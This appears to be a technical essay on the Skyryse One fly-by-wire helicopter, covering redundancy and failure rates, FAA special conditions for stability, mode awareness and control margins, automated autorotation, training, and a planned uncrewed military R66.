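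Detecting faults quickly therefore partly substitutes for a stronger structure. Under the proposal, the system must warn the crew in flight if a failure cuts the safety factor below 1.25, so they can slow down or avoid rough air. As far as practicable, the crew must also learn of faults before takeoff. If a failure occurs more often than once in 1,000 hours, Skyryse must keep the full factor of 1.5.

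These calculations are accurate only if the failure rates used in them are accurate. According to Flexjet, Skyryse claims one failure in 100 million flight hours. By the earlier 3/N rule, showing this through flying alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous flight by one helicopter. The company therefore has to rely on analysis, and in particular on having three of each critical system.

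If three computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if one in 1,000 of each computer's failures came from an error common to all three, the helicopter would lose all its computers about once in a million hours. Three copies of the same program give no protection against a mistake in that program. Skyryse describes its systems as "dissimilar" as well as triply redundant, which is the right approach, but how much it helps depends on how different the systems are.

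### A stick that no longer shows the speed

In an ordinary helicopter, the cyclic gives the pilot a rough idea of the airspeed. The FAA requires the stick to be further forward at a higher steady speed, with the throttle and collective fixed. If x is the stick's forward position and v the airspeed, this means

dx/dv > 0

Engineers call this positive static longitudinal stability. A pilot holding the stick back from its usual cruising position can feel that the helicopter is flying slowly. The FAA says it requires this stability because it gives the pilot a cue to changes of speed and a predictable response in pitch, keeps the workload acceptable, reduces the effect of gusts, and limits how much the attitude or speed changes during a short lapse of attention.

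The Skyryse One may not meet this rule. In the simulator, the pilot pushes the stick forward to request a higher speed and then lets it return to the centre. The stick is in the same place at a steady 60 or 100 knots, so the slope is zero. The test is also awkward to run, because the pilot has no collective lever to hold still and the computer adjusts the power to suit the speed.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* on this subject, which took effect on 5 June 2026, replace the slope with a requirement for "suitable" stability in any condition the helicopter normally meets, including rough air. The stick must still work in the expected direction. Test pilots also assess the workload, the cues available and how much they have to compensate for the helicopter's behaviour. That makes sense for a computer that holds the speed by itself, but it requires more judgement than plotting a slope.

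The FAA says that moving the stick forward or backward commands a pitch angle, while AIN's reviewer experienced it as commanding speed. Both descriptions can be right if the computer converts a speed request into a pitch angle, as the S-92's autopilot does.

The new design would probably have prevented the loss of speed at Sumburgh, because the computer would have added the missing power. But it cannot add power when the engine is already at its limit. If the speed then falls, the centred stick does not indicate it, and the pilot has to notice the airspeed on a screen, which the Sumburgh crew failed to do for about half a minute.

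The Citizens Rulemaking Alliance asked the FAA to publish a summary of the technical case, including flight-test results and parts of the failure analysis. The FAA refused because the information is proprietary, so outsiders can read the requirement but cannot check how well the helicopter meets it. The law restricts what the FAA can disclose.

### Which mode the helicopter is in

In a helicopter with mechanical controls, the pilot can feel actuator failures through the stick, which moves if an actuator runs away and resists if one jams. The relevant FAA rule dates from 1964 and relies on this feedback. The Skyryse stick has no mechanical connection to the rotor that could transmit it.

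In April 2026 the FAA proposed *Special Conditions* that would require a display to give pilots information they would otherwise get by touch. The system must show its current mode in a form pilots can see in any expected lighting. Its controls, indications and alerts must minimise errors and confusion, including after a failure that leaves only some functions working.

The yellow pitch label on LN-OIJ could mean two things, which shows why such a display has to be unambiguous. On the Skyryse One, the mode could also determine what the stick does. If a fault left the computer passing stick movements more directly to the rotor, a pilot used to requesting speeds would suddenly have to fly something much more like an ordinary helicopter.

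In its explanation of the proposed rule, the FAA calls for a display of the "commanded positions" of the primary flight controls, which the rule itself does not mention. That display might not be enough. On LN-OIJ, the computers were commanding the nose down while it continued to rise, so a display of the command alone would have looked reassuring. A pilot, or another computer, needs to compare the command with what the rotor is doing.

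### How much control is left

A pilot hovering in a crosswind may need to hold one pedal most of the way down to keep the nose straight. If the pedal is close to its stop, the pilot knows there is little travel left to keep a stronger gust from turning the helicopter. The sensible response is to turn into the wind or leave. The distance between a control's position and its limit is called the control margin.

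On the Skyryse One, the computer makes this correction without moving the pilot's stick. Suppose holding the heading takes 70 percent of the tail rotor's available travel, and a gust requires another 20 percent. Only 10 percent remains, but the stick stays untwisted, as it would on a calm day. Because the stick doesn't show how much travel is left, the change is more abrupt for the pilot when the tail rotor reaches its limit and the nose begins to swing.

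AIN's reviewer tried something similar in the simulator by turning the tail into a strong wind. The demonstration pilot, Skyryse's head of sales, pointed out the rotor's tilt and said the system was working harder. Because SkyOS can limit what the pilot requests but not how strong the wind is, someone flying alone would need an instrument that shows how hard the system is working.

In August 2026 the FAA proposed *Special Conditions* that would require the system to make the crew "suitably aware" when the main or tail rotor's controls approach their limits. The proposal defines "suitable" as a balance between nuisance and necessity. The agency took comments until 13 October (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Special Conditions For Skyryse Fly-By-Wire R66*).

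The definition leaves the hardest part, when and how to warn the pilot, to Skyryse and the FAA. If the demand on the tail rotor grows by 10 percentage points per second, an alert at 80 percent comes two seconds before the limit, and one at 95 percent comes half a second before. But in the gusty hover just described, the earlier alert would sound at every gust. A gauge or a vibration that grows with the demand might work better than a single alarm, because it would restore some of the information the pilot used to get from the pedals.

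### Coming down without an engine

A helicopter can still land under control if its engine stops, because air flowing up through the rotor during the descent can keep the blades turning. Pilots call this autorotation. The FAA requires every single-engine helicopter to be capable of it, according to AIN's *Skyryse achieves first automated helicopter autorotation landing* (2023).

The first task is urgent. With the blades still at the angle for powered flight, drag slows the rotor quickly. If the angle stays the same and the drag varies with the square of the rotor's speed, that speed is

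Ω = Ω₀ / (1 + P t / 2E)

where Ω₀ is the speed when the engine fails, P the power the rotor was using, E the energy stored in its rotation and t the time since the failure. For an illustrative 150 kilowatts and 450 kilojoules, the rotor loses 14 percent of its speed in one second and 25 percent in two. Lift also varies with the square of rotor speed, so after two seconds 44 percent of it has gone.

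Lowering the collective flattens the blades and reduces their drag. Skyryse (2024) says pilots have about two seconds to do this. If a computer reacted in a tenth of a second, the rotor would lose less than 2 percent of its speed, by the same formula. Automation has its clearest advantage here, since even an excellent pilot needs time to recognise the failure.

The helicopter then glides down at 1,500 to 2,000 feet per minute. Near the ground the pilot pulls the nose up in a flare, which uses forward speed to produce lift and slow the descent. At 60 knots (111 km/h), the helicopter has as much energy in its forward motion as it would gain by climbing 160 feet. Finally the pilot levels the helicopter and raises the collective, using the rotor's remaining energy to soften the touchdown. Skyryse says the flare usually starts at 40 to 100 feet, and a helicopter descending at 1,750 feet per minute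 drops 29 feet if the pilot starts it one second late.

SkyOS can control the rotor speed, the airspeed and the balance of the nose throughout. Accounts differ on whether the pilot or the system handles the flare. The system flew it in the 2023 demonstration, but AIN's reviewer started it in the simulator by pulling back on the stick. Skyryse's description lists "when to flare" as one of the pilot's two remaining choices, then includes the flare among the things the system automates. A computer with a reliable measurement of height could take over that choice, because the right height and speed for starting a flare can be calculated.

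The pilot also chooses where to land. From 1,000 feet, descending at 1,750 feet per minute and flying at 60 knots in still air, the helicopter can travel just over a kilometre in 34 seconds. A ploughed field, an empty road with wires beside it and a school playground may all be within that distance. A computer with lidar could measure slope and roughness, as the uncrewed Black Hawk does, but it would also have to compare the risk to people on the ground with the risk to those aboard. With SkyOS, the pilot still chooses the landing site, and the company stresses that the system is "not a completely autonomous system".

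If the engine stops when the helicopter is low and slow, there may be too little energy to autorotate. AIN reports that SkyOS would then use what energy there is to soften the impact. To avoid the crash, the pilot would have had to decide earlier not to hover at that height.

### When the engine has not failed

Aviation Today's *Skyryse automates helicopter autorotation but some pilots are skeptical* (2023) quotes an aeronautical engineer with about 1,000 helicopter hours, who asked how the computer would respond to a false engine-failure warning. The engineer said a human pilot would enter autorotation and then check whether the engine had really stopped.

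The concern is reasonable because real failures are rare. If an engine fails once in 100,000 hours, for example, and a faulty sensor indicates a failure once in 10,000 hours, ten out of eleven indications are false. Designers can reduce that share by requiring several measurements to agree, such as engine speed, torque and rotor speed. With enough height, the computer could also do what the engineer described and lower the collective first, then restore power if the engine proved to be running. The helicopter would lose about 90 feet in three seconds of descent at 1,750 feet per minute, so 80 feet above a car park would be too low for this check.

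The engineer also doubted that a pilot could dodge a bird quickly enough through a computer. That objection applies more to a pilot entering headings on a tablet, as in an earlier Skyryse video, than to one using a stick. Groden declined to tell Aviation Today what the software would do after a tail rotor failure, saying that the company had worked on the problem for about eight years. No software can restore the lost thrust, so the system would have to reduce the torque, perhaps by entering autorotation even though the engine still works, and the pilot would again need somewhere to land.

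### Would simpler controls prevent accidents?

Groden argues that small aircraft crash because they are needlessly hard to fly. He told AIN that more than 400 people die in US general aviation each year, and told Aviation Today that fly-by-wire had cut loss-of-control accidents in airliners by 90 percent. The comparison supports the claim that computers can keep an aircraft under control. It is weaker evidence that the Skyryse One will see a similar drop in accidents, because airliners have two professional pilots, fly between surveyed runways and have company dispatchers who help plan each flight.

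Of the three categories that dominated USHST's review of fatal helicopter accidents, SkyOS directly addresses loss of control. It should also help a pilot who enters cloud by mistake, because the helicopter stays stable when nobody touches the stick. It does much less for a pilot flying low towards a wire.

Skyryse wants to make flying "so simple and safe that anyone can fly any aircraft". An instructor showing Flexjet the simulator suggested a new licence, valid only for aircraft with SkyOS, that would let students skip some traditional lessons. The instructor said people who had never flown sometimes learned faster than pilots because they had no old habits to unlearn. Trescott reports in *We Fly* that some of the first orders came from aeroplane pilots who wanted to move to helicopters.

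A student who no longer needs weeks to learn to hover could spend that time on weather, route planning and emergency landing sites. The risk is that the student will instead fly fewer hours before getting a licence. Pilots learn much of what they know about weather by flying in it, including during lessons meant to teach something else.

Owners of the Skyryse One could also fly in harder conditions. Robinson's R66 is approved only for visual flight, but Skyryse promises that the One will be approved for instrument flight and cost $2 million, against more than $3.5 million for a conventional helicopter with that approval. An owner with an instrument rating could then legally take off under low cloud that would once have kept them on the ground. The pilot would still have to judge fuel, icing and the weather at the alternative airport. N72EX's pilot was experienced and had a four-axis autopilot,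 but still continued into cloud.

Whether the change saves lives depends on how it affects the rates of fatal accidents from poor control and from poor decisions. If the two rates start out equal and SkyOS prevents 80 percent of the accidents from poor control, the total falls by 40 percent. But easier flying could also bring in less experienced pilots and encourage flights in worse weather. If that raised the rate of accidents from poor decisions by 80 percent, the benefit would disappear. Nobody has the data to estimate either change, because no customer has yet flown the helicopter.

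There is a good case for giving these controls to fully trained pilots, provided the computers are as reliable as Skyryse claims, but a much weaker case for shortening the training. For a licence limited to SkyOS, a regulator could reasonably drop lessons in coordinating the collective and pedals, but it would need to keep the lessons in judgement and add practice with degraded modes. It could relax the training later if the accident record justified it.

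### The same system with nobody aboard

On 24 June 2026 Skyryse and Robinson announced an uncrewed R66 for military use. *Skyryse, Robinson Announce R66 UAS Partnership* (Ryan, 2026) says it is to carry out reconnaissance, launch other devices from the air and work alongside crewed aircraft. *Robinson, Skyryse to Turn R66 Helicopter Into a UAS* (Daleo, 2026) notes that Robinson had presented a planned family of autonomous helicopters in March. The partners emphasise quantity and price. Greet says Robinson could theoretically build more than 1,000 aircraft a year, although it normally builds about 300.

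Adapting this helicopter to fly without a pilot at the controls should be fairly easy. SkyOS already accepts a speed, a height and a heading typed into a screen, and a route planner or an operator on the ground could send it the same requests. The flight computer would not need to distinguish between these sources.

The pilot's other work is harder to replace. The FAA wants someone to notice when the tail rotor is near its limit, understand a change of mode and slow down after a structural warning. In the uncrewed version, either an operator must do this over a data link or Skyryse must write software that responds to each warning. If the link was working, an operator would have about half a minute after an engine failure at 1,000 feet to choose a field from a camera picture.

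Groden called the partnership's planned aircraft "proven", though the companies gave no results from an uncrewed R66. They could test the claim with safety pilots aboard by simulating engine failures over varied ground, with the data link off and at points not given to the software in advance. The useful figure would be how often the pilots would have accepted the landing site the software selected.
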